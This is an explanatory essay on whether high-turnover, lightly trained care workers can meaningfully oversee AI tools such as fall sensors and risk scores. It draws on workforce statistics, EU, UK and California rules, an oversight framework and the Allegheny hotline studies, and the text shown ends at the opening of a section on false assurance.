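# Human oversight of AI by high-turnover, lightly trained frontline workers

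## Who oversees AI in care work, and how long they stay

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does and can question, reject or stop it. Rules on AI, including the European Union's, often call for this where a wrong output could hurt somebody. A good deal of AI now runs where no specialist is present, although people usually picture the overseer as one, such as a radiologist who reads a scan alongside the software. In a care home at night, in a private house or at a shop door, the output goes to a frontline overseer, a worker who deals directly with the people affected and whose employer also expects them to check the system. That worker may have started last month after two weeks of training and may leave within a few months.

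Frontline workers' ability to catch an AI system's mistakes depends on their attention, their training and how long they stay in the job. Researchers have mostly studied these factors separately. No study appears to have measured how well staff detect AI errors as turnover rises, so any link between the two is an inference. Care work is a sensible place to start because it employs a very large number of lightly trained, high-turnover workers, and there are fairly good figures on them.

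### The workers, their pay and their training

A direct care worker helps older or disabled people with daily tasks such as eating, dressing, bathing and getting from bed to chair. The United States had nearly 5.4 million of them in 2024, according to *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), the yearly fact book from PHI, a research and advocacy organisation for this workforce. Nearly 3.2 million are home care workers, who go into private homes. About 687,000 are residential care aides in group homes and assisted living, and about 492,000 are nursing assistants in nursing homes. Most of the rest work in hospitals and other settings. Official statistics mostly count direct support professionals, who help people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, as personal care aides.

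The median wage for the whole group was $17.36 an hour in 2024, and $16.77 in home care. Nearly half of home care workers are part-time and 17 percent work only part of the year, so their median annual income is $22,429. The King's Fund's *Social care 360* reports that the median care worker outside local government in England earned £12.00 an hour in March 2025. It also reports that a care worker with several years' experience earns on average 7p an hour more than one with less than a year, down from 33p in 2016. Over a 37-hour week that is about £2.60. Employers pay almost nothing extra for experience, which is a large part of what a worker would bring to checking an AI system.

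According to PHI, 23 percent of US home care workers report speaking limited or no English, which makes that checking harder if alerts and their explanations arrive as English text. PHI also estimates that at least 1.5 million home care workers, some of them relatives of the client, are "independent providers" whom the client hires through programmes under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Many of them will have no agency supervisor to ring when a device does something odd.

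Where the law requires training, it is short. US federal regulations set a minimum of 75 hours, about two weeks of full-time work, for nursing assistants in nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid money and for home health aides at agencies that do. The required subjects concern care, such as infection control and safe transfers, and do not include checking automated alerts. Personal care aides, who do much of the work in private homes, have no federal training standard. According to PHI (2013), any training beyond the federal requirements is up to states and individual employers. Personal care aides in one state may therefore have taken a long course, while those in another started work after a morning's induction.

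### How many leave

The turnover rate is the number of workers who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. US home care figures come mainly from Activated Insights, a company that sells services to care agencies and publishes a yearly benchmarking report on them. Its rate for 2023 was 79.2 percent, according to *Home Care's Industry-Wide Turnover Rate Reaches Nearly 80%* (Famakinwa, 2024). For 2025 it was 75.5 percent, according to *Recruiting & Retaining Caregivers in 2026* (HHAeXchange, 2026), a post by a firm that makes software for the same agencies. Because this is an industry benchmark and not an official count, the drop of under four points is too small to read much into. The figures are more useful for showing the general level of turnover, about three departures a year for every four jobs.

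Turnover looks worse in nursing homes, where PHI puts the median among nursing assistants at nearly 100 percent, "according to the most recent analysis". This means that in about half of the homes, the year's departures roughly equal or outnumber the nursing assistants on the payroll. The figure is dated, though, since an earlier PHI brief already cited a median of 99 percent from a study older than the 2023 home care benchmark.

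The usual estimate of annual turnover among direct support professionals is about 40 percent. The main source on these workers is a survey of provider agencies by a partnership of state disability agencies and researchers. National Core Indicators' *SotW IDD 2024 At a Glance* (2025) summarises the 2024 results. It reports that average turnover was lower in 2024 in 14 of the 24 states that took part in both 2023 and 2024, so turnover may be falling slightly.

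Turnover is far lower in England, at about a third of the rate in American home care. It fell to 23.6 percent across adult social care in 2025/26, according to figures from the workforce charity Skills for Care reported in Tomorrow’s Care's *The Care Workers’ Charity Responds to Skills for Care’s Latest Workforce Report*. That rate includes managers and other roles, so it is a little lower than a rate for care workers alone would be. A year earlier, the rate among independent employers, which excludes local authorities, was 24.7 percent, down from 25.8, according to The Care Home Environment's *New report shows adult social care’s £77.8bn contribution*. Skills for Care's data are unusually good for this field. They cover more than 750,000 people in over 21,000 locations, in a sector with 1.59 million filled posts, according to Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level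 in a decade*.

### Why a turnover rate does not show tenure

For oversight, the experience of the workers on shift matters more than how many have left. The relevant measure is therefore tenure, meaning how long a worker has been with the current employer, rather than the turnover rate.

A nursing home with 50 aides and 50 departures a year has a turnover rate of 100 percent, close to the American median. At that rate, all the aides would be new each year only if each one left exactly once a year.

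Suppose instead that every aide is equally likely to leave at any moment, however long they have worked there, and that the home fills each vacancy immediately. Then the share of aides who have been there longer than t years is e^(−rt), where r is the annual turnover rate (1 for 100 percent). At 100 percent turnover, about 37 percent of the aides have been there over a year, and about 22 percent have been there under three months.

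Now suppose that 30 of the aides are long-serving and never leave, while the other 20 posts turn over 2.5 times a year. That also makes 50 departures a year. About 63 percent of staff now have more than a year's tenure: all 30 long-serving aides and a few of the people in the other 20 posts.

| | Everyone equally likely to leave | 30 aides stay, 20 posts turn over 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
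| Departures in a year | 50 | 50 |
| Turnover rate | 100% | 100% |
| Staff with under three months | 22% | 19% |
| Staff with three months to a year | 41% | 18% |
| Staff with over a year | 37% | 63% |

Both homes have about ten near-beginners at any time, and both must induct 50 people a year, roughly one a week. In the home with the stable core, a beginner on a shift of three or four will usually have someone experienced within reach, unless the rota puts all the new people on nights. In the other home, a beginner could easily be working with colleagues who are only a few months ahead.

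Real workplaces probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and there is decent evidence that turnover varies among both workers and employers. Skills for Care linked five things to staying: competitive pay, a stable contract, access to training, a relevant qualification and full-time hours. Turnover was 42.2 percent among workers with none of the five, against 14.4 percent in the comparison group, according to National Health Executive's *Adult social care sector grows £77.8 billion despite ongoing workforce challenges*. American home care cooperatives had turnover of 38 percent in 2024, against 75 percent for the industry, according to NCBA CLUSA's *New report shows putting caregivers and clients first isn’t just good values*. NCBA CLUSA is a trade association for cooperatives and has an interest in the result, but it is hard to explain a gap that large by promotion alone. The cooperatives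 also paid about $2 an hour more.

Training is linked to a smaller and less certain difference in turnover. Care workers in England who had received some training had turnover of 25.1 percent, against 30.4 percent for those with none, according to The Care Home Environment's *Skills for Care encourages care staff to keep learning in 2026*. Training may help to keep people, but someone who quits in the third week has had little time to be trained, which would produce the same pattern even if training had no effect.

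Direct figures on tenure are rarer than turnover rates, but one exists for direct support professionals. Of those working at the end of 2024 in 3,936 agencies across 26 states and the District of Columbia, 39.1 percent had been with their employer for a year or less, according to Open Minds' *Turnover & Staffing Remain Key Concerns For I/DD Direct Support Professional Workforce*. That is somewhat more than the 33 percent the equal-chances formula predicts at a turnover rate of 40 percent. Growth could explain the difference, since new posts add newcomers without anyone leaving. By the same formula, about 47 percent of American home care workers and about 79 percent of England's care workforce have more than a year's tenure. These are rough estimates, but an individual home could get its own figure from its payroll.

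### Where the leavers go

Care workers who leave an employer often stay in care work. Kim and Stepick, in *Moving Within and Out of Direct Care*, used a US government household survey that records a person's occupation in the current year and the year before. Of people who had worked in direct care the year before, 81 percent were still in direct care, 7 percent had moved to another occupation, 3 percent were unemployed and 8 percent had left the labour force.

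Together with home care turnover of 75 to 80 percent, this suggests that many departures are moves from one care employer to another. The comparison is rough. The survey covers 2020 to 2023, when the pandemic badly disrupted care work, and comparing two years can miss someone who tried the job for six weeks and quit. Kim and Stepick also state that they measured occupations, not employers. Still, a newly hired aide has quite possibly done the job before.

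An experienced aide who moves to a new home brings general care skills, such as how to lift someone safely, recognize a stroke, or tell when a wound needs a nurse. But the aide does not yet know which residents wander at night, how often the alarm system gives false alarms, or whom to call at three in the morning. Habits from the old home may also mislead. Someone who spent a year with a sensor that often gave false alarms may be slow to respond to a more reliable one. An aide with ten years in care and ten days in the building therefore oversees AI with long experience of care but little of the home, and a tenure figure measures only the time in the home.

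### What AI does in care

More than half of the 465 US home care agencies that answered HHAeXchange's survey were using, testing or evaluating AI, according to *2026 Homecare Insights* (2026). The share using AI daily is presumably smaller, since "evaluating" can mean very little and HHAeXchange sells to these agencies.

The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (April 2026) gives the fullest account of what the tools do. It takes 40 responsibilities, 20 of home care workers and 20 of agencies, and looks for AI products that touch each one. Products for falls use cameras, wall-mounted motion sensors, pressure sensors in beds and floors, and watches. The software learns how a person usually moves and sends an alert when the pattern changes. For vital signs, wearables monitor the heart around the clock. Medication dispensers release doses on schedule, send reminders and flag missed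 or wrong doses. AI tools also help with records, for instance by turning a worker's spoken account of a visit into a written note, which needs to be checked against what happened.

How well these tools work is mostly unknown. The National Council on Aging found "very few examples of rigorous, independent evaluations" that would confirm the benefits vendors describe. A pill dispenser called SPEC 2.04 is a partial exception, since a peer-reviewed study found better adherence and fewer adverse events from wrong doses. Kami Vision's fall-detection camera is more typical, in that the claim of 99.5 percent accuracy comes from the company itself.

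A single accuracy score like that does not separate missed falls from false alarms, so a care home cannot tell from it how many false alarms staff will face. Suppose, for illustration, that cameras across a home classify 2,000 ordinary movements a day and wrongly label half a percent of them as falls. Staff get ten false alarms a day, or seventy a week. If residents fall twice a week and the cameras catch both falls, 70 of the week's 72 alerts are false, even though the system is 99.5 percent accurate.

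The National Council on Aging is hopeful about the division of labour. It says continuous monitoring by the machine frees the worker to give full attention to the physical transfer, or to interpret a worrying pattern in light of the client's health history. This is reasonable, since no aide can watch a monitor while lifting someone. But if the worker stops watching because the sensor is on, nobody will catch what the sensor misses. Interpreting a pattern in light of a client's history also takes someone who knows the client, so this arrangement leaves workers with the tasks that newcomers are worst placed to do.

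### One alert, from sensor to aide

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows what the checking involves. At 3:10 a.m., a sensor in room 12 detects a quick drop in height, then stillness. The software matches this to a fall pattern and messages the night aide's handset. The aide is two doors away, halfway through changing another resident's bed while that resident sits on the edge of a chair.

Oversight starts before anyone has seen room 12, when the aide has to choose between leaving an unsteady person alone and letting a possible fall wait for three minutes. The handset shows a room number, the words "possible fall" and perhaps a confidence score. An aide who has worked there for two years might know that the resident in 12 kneels down to look for slippers, that the sensor also goes off when the duvet slides to the floor, or that this resident fell twice last month and never calls out. An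 aide in their third week has only the message to go on.

If the aide goes and finds the resident on the floor, the alert was right, and the aide uses ordinary care skills, checking for injury before moving the resident and then calling the nurse. It is harder to judge the alert when the resident is sitting quietly in bed, because either the system was wrong or the resident fell and climbed back in. Asking the resident may not help, since PHI notes that more than a third of people in long-term care have some form of dementia. The aide also may not have learned how to ask someone with dementia. In England, only 38 percent of the care workforce had dementia training on record in 2025/26, according to Dementia Community's *Skills for Care publish ‘The state of the adult social care sector’*. So the aide looks for bruises and a change in how the resident stands, which again is easier for someone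 who saw the resident stand yesterday.

Then the aide must close the alert. Tapping "false alarm" is an override, a human decision to reject or change an AI output. If the resident did fall, it is a false override, one that rejects a correct output, and the day shift will read in the record that nothing happened. The aide can instead escalate, which means passing the doubtful case to someone with more expertise or authority, here the nurse. That works if a nurse is on duty, if the aide knows that calling about an uncertain alert is acceptable, and if the last few calls were not met with irritation.

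A sensor set to detect quick drops can also miss a fall, sending no alert when a resident slides slowly off a mattress. To catch this, the aide would have to walk the corridor at night and look in, which seems unnecessary when the handset is silent.

In a private home, the link between the AI's alerts and the worker can be even weaker. The Kami camera described by the National Council on Aging sends its alerts to the client's relatives. The home care worker, who may be there for a few hours a day, might learn of an alert only if one of them mentions it.

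### Automation bias and skill decay

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without enough independent checking. It leads to two types of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. For example, a medication app marks the morning dose as missed when the client has taken it, and the worker gives the dose again. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an aide skips the walk down the corridor because no alert sounded, and a resident who has fallen lies on the floor until six. Omission errors are harder to see from outside because they leave no record of a decision to review later.

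An aide who ignores an alert after responding to sixty false alarms is relying on the system too little, whereas automation bias means relying on it too much. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Telling staff to doubt the system more may reduce commission errors but also delay help after more real falls.

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. An aide who learned to count a pulse and breaths by hand, and who then works for a year with clients whose watches do it, may count badly on the day a watch fails. Turnover is different because the departing aide still has the skill and takes it to another employer. The 50-aide home loses knowledge from its 20 fast-moving posts when their holders leave. The 30 aides who stay keep their knowledge of room 12, but they could still be out of practice at everything the sensors have been doing for them.

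## What oversight rules ask, and the case for asking it of frontline workers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, describes in unusual detail what a person overseeing AI should be able to do. It does not bind care homes in England or the United States, where the best figures on care staff turnover come from. It is still a useful standard for assessing their staff, because it covers medical devices and several other tools that care workers encounter, and a company that sells monitors in many countries may design one product to comply with it.

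*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened and delayed parts of the EU's AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes line by line.

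### Duties on makers and employers

The Act splits duties between the provider, which develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it, and the deployer, which uses it. For a monitor in a care home, the provider is usually the company that makes it and the deployer is the home. The main oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 is about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

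- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Because the provider's duty is to "enable" oversight, it could satisfy much of this with a clear display, accurate instructions and a working stop button, whether or not the aide on duty has understood any of it. Under Article 9(5), the provider must also consider, when reducing risks, the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect at the deployer, and the setting in which people will use the system. A company that sells to nursing homes should therefore design for someone with a couple of weeks' training, and would have trouble arguing that it had expected a nurse to read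 every alert.

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system's operation, tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

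Article 27 also requires private bodies that provide public services, which could include some care providers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. They must update the assessment when one of its elements changes, but the article does not specify whether losing half the night staff counts as such a change.

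A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Facial recognition at a shop door is an example. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can lift this requirement by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate there. The system's logs must also identify the people who verified the match.

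The same rule might apply to a care home whose camera uses facial recognition to identify a resident with dementia who is heading out of the front door. At night, only one aide may be on the floor. An aide two corridors away who has only the camera's message would be acting on its match, while an aide who can see the resident at the door arguably no longer is.

### What happened to the literacy duty

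Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones. For most of the tools in a care home, it is the only one of these duties that matters, and it is the one that the 2026 amendments weakened.

The old version required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The new version requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Under both versions, employers should take account of their staff's knowledge, experience and training, and of the people on whom they use the system.

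The European Commission first proposed going further by dropping the direct duty on companies and leaving governments to encourage literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. The European Parliament rejected that and proposed the "support" wording, which survived almost word for word. The EU softened the duty because, according to its amending regulation, a strict one did not suit every kind of company and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones.

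For a workforce with high turnover the change matters more than it might in an office. "A sufficient level" describes a result, and an employer could only claim that result if the people now on the rota had reached it. "Support" describes an activity. A home that puts a half-hour video on its intranet has arguably supported literacy, even if most of the people who watched it have left. (The old duty had its own escape clause in "to their best extent", so the gap between the two versions is narrower than it first looks.)

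The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so the deployer of a high-risk system must still assign oversight to someone competent and trained. The requirements are therefore much stricter for high-risk tools than for others, and it matters a good deal how a care product is classified.

### Which care tools count as high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. This applies only if the product must be assessed by an outside body. Duties for these systems begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

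The classifications below are a reading of the Act's text. The only official guidance so far appears to be the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Such guidelines will not be binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but national authorities are expected to follow them.

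| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart monitor sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk from August 2028 | Annex I includes medical devices |
| Fall camera sold for general monitoring, with no medical claim | Probably not high-risk | No outside assessment on health or safety grounds |
| Software that turns a spoken account of a visit into notes | Probably not high-risk | Clerical help, not a listed use |
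| Software that a public authority uses to decide who gets home care | High-risk from December 2027 | Annex III covers eligibility for essential public services |
| Software that ranks emergency calls from alarm pendants | Probably high-risk from December 2027 | Annex III covers the sorting of emergency calls |
| Software that infers emotions from a resident's face | High-risk from December 2027 | Annex III covers emotion recognition |
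| App that allocates visits according to each worker's past behaviour | High-risk from December 2027 | Annex III covers the management of workers |

In the last row the aide is the person the system judges, and the overseer would presumably be a manager.

The fall camera is hard to classify. The amended Act defines a safety function as preventing or mitigating risks to people's health and safety. That function makes the camera high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment under one of the listed laws, even if everyone in the building treats it as safety equipment. The amendments also exclude products that need such assessment only because of their radio signals. The classification depends partly on the purpose the provider declares, so two cameras with much the same software could be classified differently. An aide answering alerts from the less regulated camera would do the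 same job, with the same consequences for the resident, but the employer would have to provide only the "support" in Article 4.

Even high-risk tools may be exempt for years, because Article 111 excludes systems placed on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the exemption applies if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market in time, and the provider may keep selling identical units. A private care home could therefore buy a 2027 heart monitor in 2029 without taking on the duties of Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

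The Act also leaves a gap in private homes, because it does not count someone as a deployer for using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. If a daughter buys a fall-detection camera for her father's flat, she has no duty to train the home care worker who visits him. The worker's agency might become a deployer if it tells staff to rely on the camera, but probably not if it merely knows the camera is there.

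### What each duty needs from the person on shift

These provisions all place duties on the company that makes the system or the organisation that uses it, not on the aide. But each works only if the person on shift has what it requires, whether that is expertise, time, authority or enough continuity in the job to learn what normal looks like.

| Duty | Who it binds | What it needs from the person on shift |
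|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Art. 4) | Provider and deployer | No set level |
| Enable overseers to understand and interpret the system (Art. 14) | Provider | Expertise, and continuity to recognise unusual output |
| Enable awareness of automation bias (Art. 14) | Provider | Some training, and time to check |
| Enable override and stopping (Art. 14) | Provider | Authority and time |
| Two separate checks of a biometric match (Art. 14) | Provider, through design, and deployer, before acting | Two trained people with authority, both available |
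| Assign competent overseers (Art. 26) | Deployer | Expertise and authority, with support |
| Monitor the system and report problems (Art. 26) | Deployer | Continuity, since some faults show only over weeks |

Expertise and authority appear explicitly in the text, but continuity does not, even though two of the duties depend on it. Suppose a bed sensor becomes less sensitive after a software update. An aide who has worked with it for a year may notice that it triggers fewer alerts. A newcomer has no earlier period to compare it with, and classroom training about AI would not supply one.

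Time is missing too, unless "support" covers it. An employer could give an aide the right to override any alert but staff the night shift so thinly that the aide has twenty seconds to decide.

The duty to assign competent people applies to whoever has the job now. On a plain reading, a home that puts an untrained starter in charge of a high-risk monitor on Monday night is in breach that night, however well it trained the person who left on Friday. A home with 50 aides and 50 departures a year would have to meet the duty again, for a new aide, about once a week.

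The Act does not require this person to be an aide. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff to carry out the oversight measures, so a home could assign the task to the shift nurse or a small team at head office. Assigning it to frontline workers therefore needs a justification.

### The United Kingdom and California

British and Californian law instead set out how much a human must do before a decision stops counting as automated.

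Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, among other safeguards. Cutting an older person's care package would very likely have such an effect, though most fall alerts would not. The Act does not specify how much training the human needs, so much will depend on guidance and the facts of each case.

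The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making are more specific. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs and health care services, must comply from 1 January 2027. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employee who clicks "approve" on every recommendation and cannot reject any would not count.

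Both tests require something close to expertise and authority, and California's also implies that the reviewer needs time, since nobody can review other information in two seconds. As in the EU, the obligations fall on the organisation. But in the EU human oversight adds to an employer's other duties, whereas in Britain and California enough human involvement exempts a decision from some of the rules, which gives an employer a reason to describe a cursory check as a real one.

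### An aide in the second week

Legal duties are a rather indirect way to find out whether a particular person can do the job. A better tool comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

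- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

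How much of each of the four is enough depends on the setting. One example is an aide in their second week on the job who works nights in a home with fall sensors and wearable heart monitors.

The aide has considerable causal power over a single fall alert, because the aide can walk to the room, help the resident and call the nurse, none of which the sensor can do. A new aide has less power over the system, since they almost certainly cannot change a sensor's settings and may not know who can. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which look like ways to intervene but change nothing, such as a broken stop button. Other examples would be a form for reporting faulty sensors that no manager reads, or a nurse's phone number that nobody answers at 3 a.m.

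Knowledge is the condition that new workers most obviously fail to meet, but the gap matters more for some alerts than others. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. When the alert reads "possible fall", the aide can often settle most of the question by looking, because anybody can recognise a person lying on the floor. A message that a resident's resting heart rate has crept up over ten days is much harder to judge. The aide would need to know the resident's usual state, any recent change of medicine and how often the watch sends such messages for no reason. An aide in the second week knows none of this and cannot learn it by looking at the resident.

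An employer could reasonably have new staff oversee outputs that they can check on the spot by looking. If checking an output requires knowing the history, the employer could assign it to someone who knows that history, or who at least has the authority and time to read the file.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean something closer to fitness for duty than to character. They give the example of a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, and also mention severe sleep deprivation. In their scheme, exhaustion and automation bias both count against self-control and knowledge. A new night worker has probably not adjusted to the hours yet. An aide who is halfway through moving another resident when the alert comes has a slightly different problem. The aide could still go, but only by leaving that resident at risk, which is more a conflict between two duties than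 a loss of control.

As for intentions, there is no reason to think a new aide cares less about residents than an experienced one, but other wishes can compete with that care. Someone on probation may want to avoid waking the nurse for nothing, or to finish the round on time. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can help or hurt. A worker who must justify decisions may pay closer attention, but one who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the same four conditions with advice for interface designers. It adds that designers may not be able to stop people with bad motives from overseeing badly, but could make good intentions more likely by making the experience motivating and satisfying.

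On this reading, the aide in week two is fairly good at overseeing fall alerts that go off, poor at overseeing health trends, and barely able to oversee the sensor's long-run performance. This judgement applies a philosophical definition to a hypothetical worker, and nobody has tested it on real aides.

Sterz and colleagues also compare the four conditions with the text of Article 14 as it stood in 2024, before its final adoption. The override and the stop button match causal power and self-control, and the requirements to understand and interpret match knowledge. Intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law deals with actions. They call the list in Article 14(4) a loose collection of things that seemed useful, and find it odd that it singles out automation bias when exhaustion and motivation also affect oversight. That complaint is fair for a night shift in a care home, where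 the AI system's provider can add an on-screen warning about automation bias but can't do much about a worker's double shift.

They also hold that the first three conditions in their definition together make someone morally responsible for reducing a risk. An aide who lacked the knowledge to spot an error was therefore not morally responsible for catching it, whatever the job description says, but a manager who had the knowledge and the power to act would be. They caution against treating this as a legal test. People's sense of their own part in an outcome seems to follow the same pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash.

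### Why ask the frontline at all

With so many gaps, it might seem better to leave new aides out of oversight. There are good reasons not to.

The plainest reason to ask aides to do this is that they are in the building. When a sensor reports a fall, somebody has to go to the room, and that person will see within seconds whether the report is true. A specialist in a control centre could know far more about the software and still have to telephone the aide to ask. Delay matters too, because an override that arrives from head office forty minutes later is of little use to someone who has fallen.

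Aides also know things that the system does not record. A motion sensor registers that Mrs B got up six times in the night, but the aide may know that her son visited and that she drank three cups of tea. Some of this knowledge takes months to build, but much of it comes from a single shift or from asking her. Sterz and colleagues mention several hopes for human oversight, including that people judge individual and unusual cases better than software does. Unusual cases arise every day in care homes.

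The aide also doesn't have to be better than the machine. Suppose a sensor misses one fall in ten, and an aide who walks the corridor every hour finds half of the people it missed. Together they miss one fall in twenty. An aide who spots only half of all falls is therefore a valuable addition to the sensor, even though she would be a bad replacement for it. This improvement depends on the aide making her rounds independently of the sensor's alerts. If she checks only the rooms where the sensor has raised an alert, she finds none of the falls it missed, and one in ten still goes unnoticed.

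If aides have no authority to reject an output, a wrong one stands until someone senior is free. If a dispenser records a dose as missed when the aide has just watched the client swallow it, a rule requiring the aide to give another would be dangerous. Most people would want the aide to be able to withhold the second dose, whether in their first week on the job or their tenth year.

These arguments show that frontline workers are well placed to catch errors. Some of the better real-world evidence on whether they actually do comes from a telephone hotline.

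### The hotline screeners

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk tool that turns hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being placed in care outside the home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

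The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often reading a zero where the records held another value, so some workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used these accidental errors, which no ethics committee would have let researchers introduce deliberately, to study what people do with wrong scores in real cases.

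The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports without a score, and reports about families already under investigation. For the remaining 11,802 reports, they recalculated the score that the tool should have shown.

The staff took some account of the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 percent of reports overall, but the mix changed. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

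They had not followed it blindly either. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. Because the 66 percent includes the mistaken cases, the rate for correctly marked ones must have been a little higher, and the true gap somewhat wider than nine points.

The results were more striking when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the group whose scores were too low and for only 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the workers had picked out families with real needs. There was no clear pattern when the displayed score was too high, except in the top band.

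This is encouraging, but the nine-point gap is modest. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Some of those cases may have warranted investigation for other reasons, since "wrongly" here means that the mark didn't match the tool's own corrected score, and the score was only one reason to investigate.

The screeners also may not have noticed any errors. They could hear the caller and look up the correct records in the county's data system. A screener who decided mainly from the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, would depart from it most often when it was wrong, even if she never suspected a fault. If that happened, the protection came from having a second source of information and the time to use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also name access to other information as a key factor, though their data could not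 separate its effect from other causes.

Later research on the same hotline had broadly similar results. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of decisions and interviews with the workers. The tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points, though their effect on accuracy was less clear. The interviews suggest that workers narrowed the gap by looking at the whole case and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limits.

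### How far screeners resemble care aides

Like aides, the screeners were frontline staff, not AI specialists. They received a score with no explanation, much as an aide receives a room number and two words. They also had information from outside the system, such as the caller's voice and account, and an aide standing in the room arguably has more such information.

Most of the differences make oversight harder for the aide than for the screener. Screeners worked at a desk with a records system open and could inspect the data before deciding, which an aide at 3 a.m. often cannot do. Every case also reached the screener as a phone call, which prompted the screener to think about the family even when its score was far too low. An aide gets no prompt when a fall sensor misses a fall. The study's best result, that screeners corrected scores that were too low, is therefore the one that carries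 over least well to omission errors in care.

Experience is an even bigger difference. The Allegheny staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and already knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues highlight this experience and ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they could not determine this from their study.

By the equal-chances formula, the share of today's care staff who were there before a tool arrived two years ago is e^(−2r), where r is the annual turnover rate. That share is about 14 percent at the 100 percent turnover typical of American nursing assistants, 22 percent at the 75.5 percent reported for US home care, and 62 percent at England's 23.6 percent. So two years after the sensors arrive, an American nursing home could have very few aides who had ever done the job there without them.

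Many of the newcomers will have worked in care elsewhere, perhaps in homes without such tools, and so will bring some of the experience of working unaided that the Allegheny screeners had. Newcomers will bring less of this experience as more employers buy the same tools.

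## The case that frontline oversight gives false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Nearly all assume that people can do this job, but they rarely cite evidence for it.

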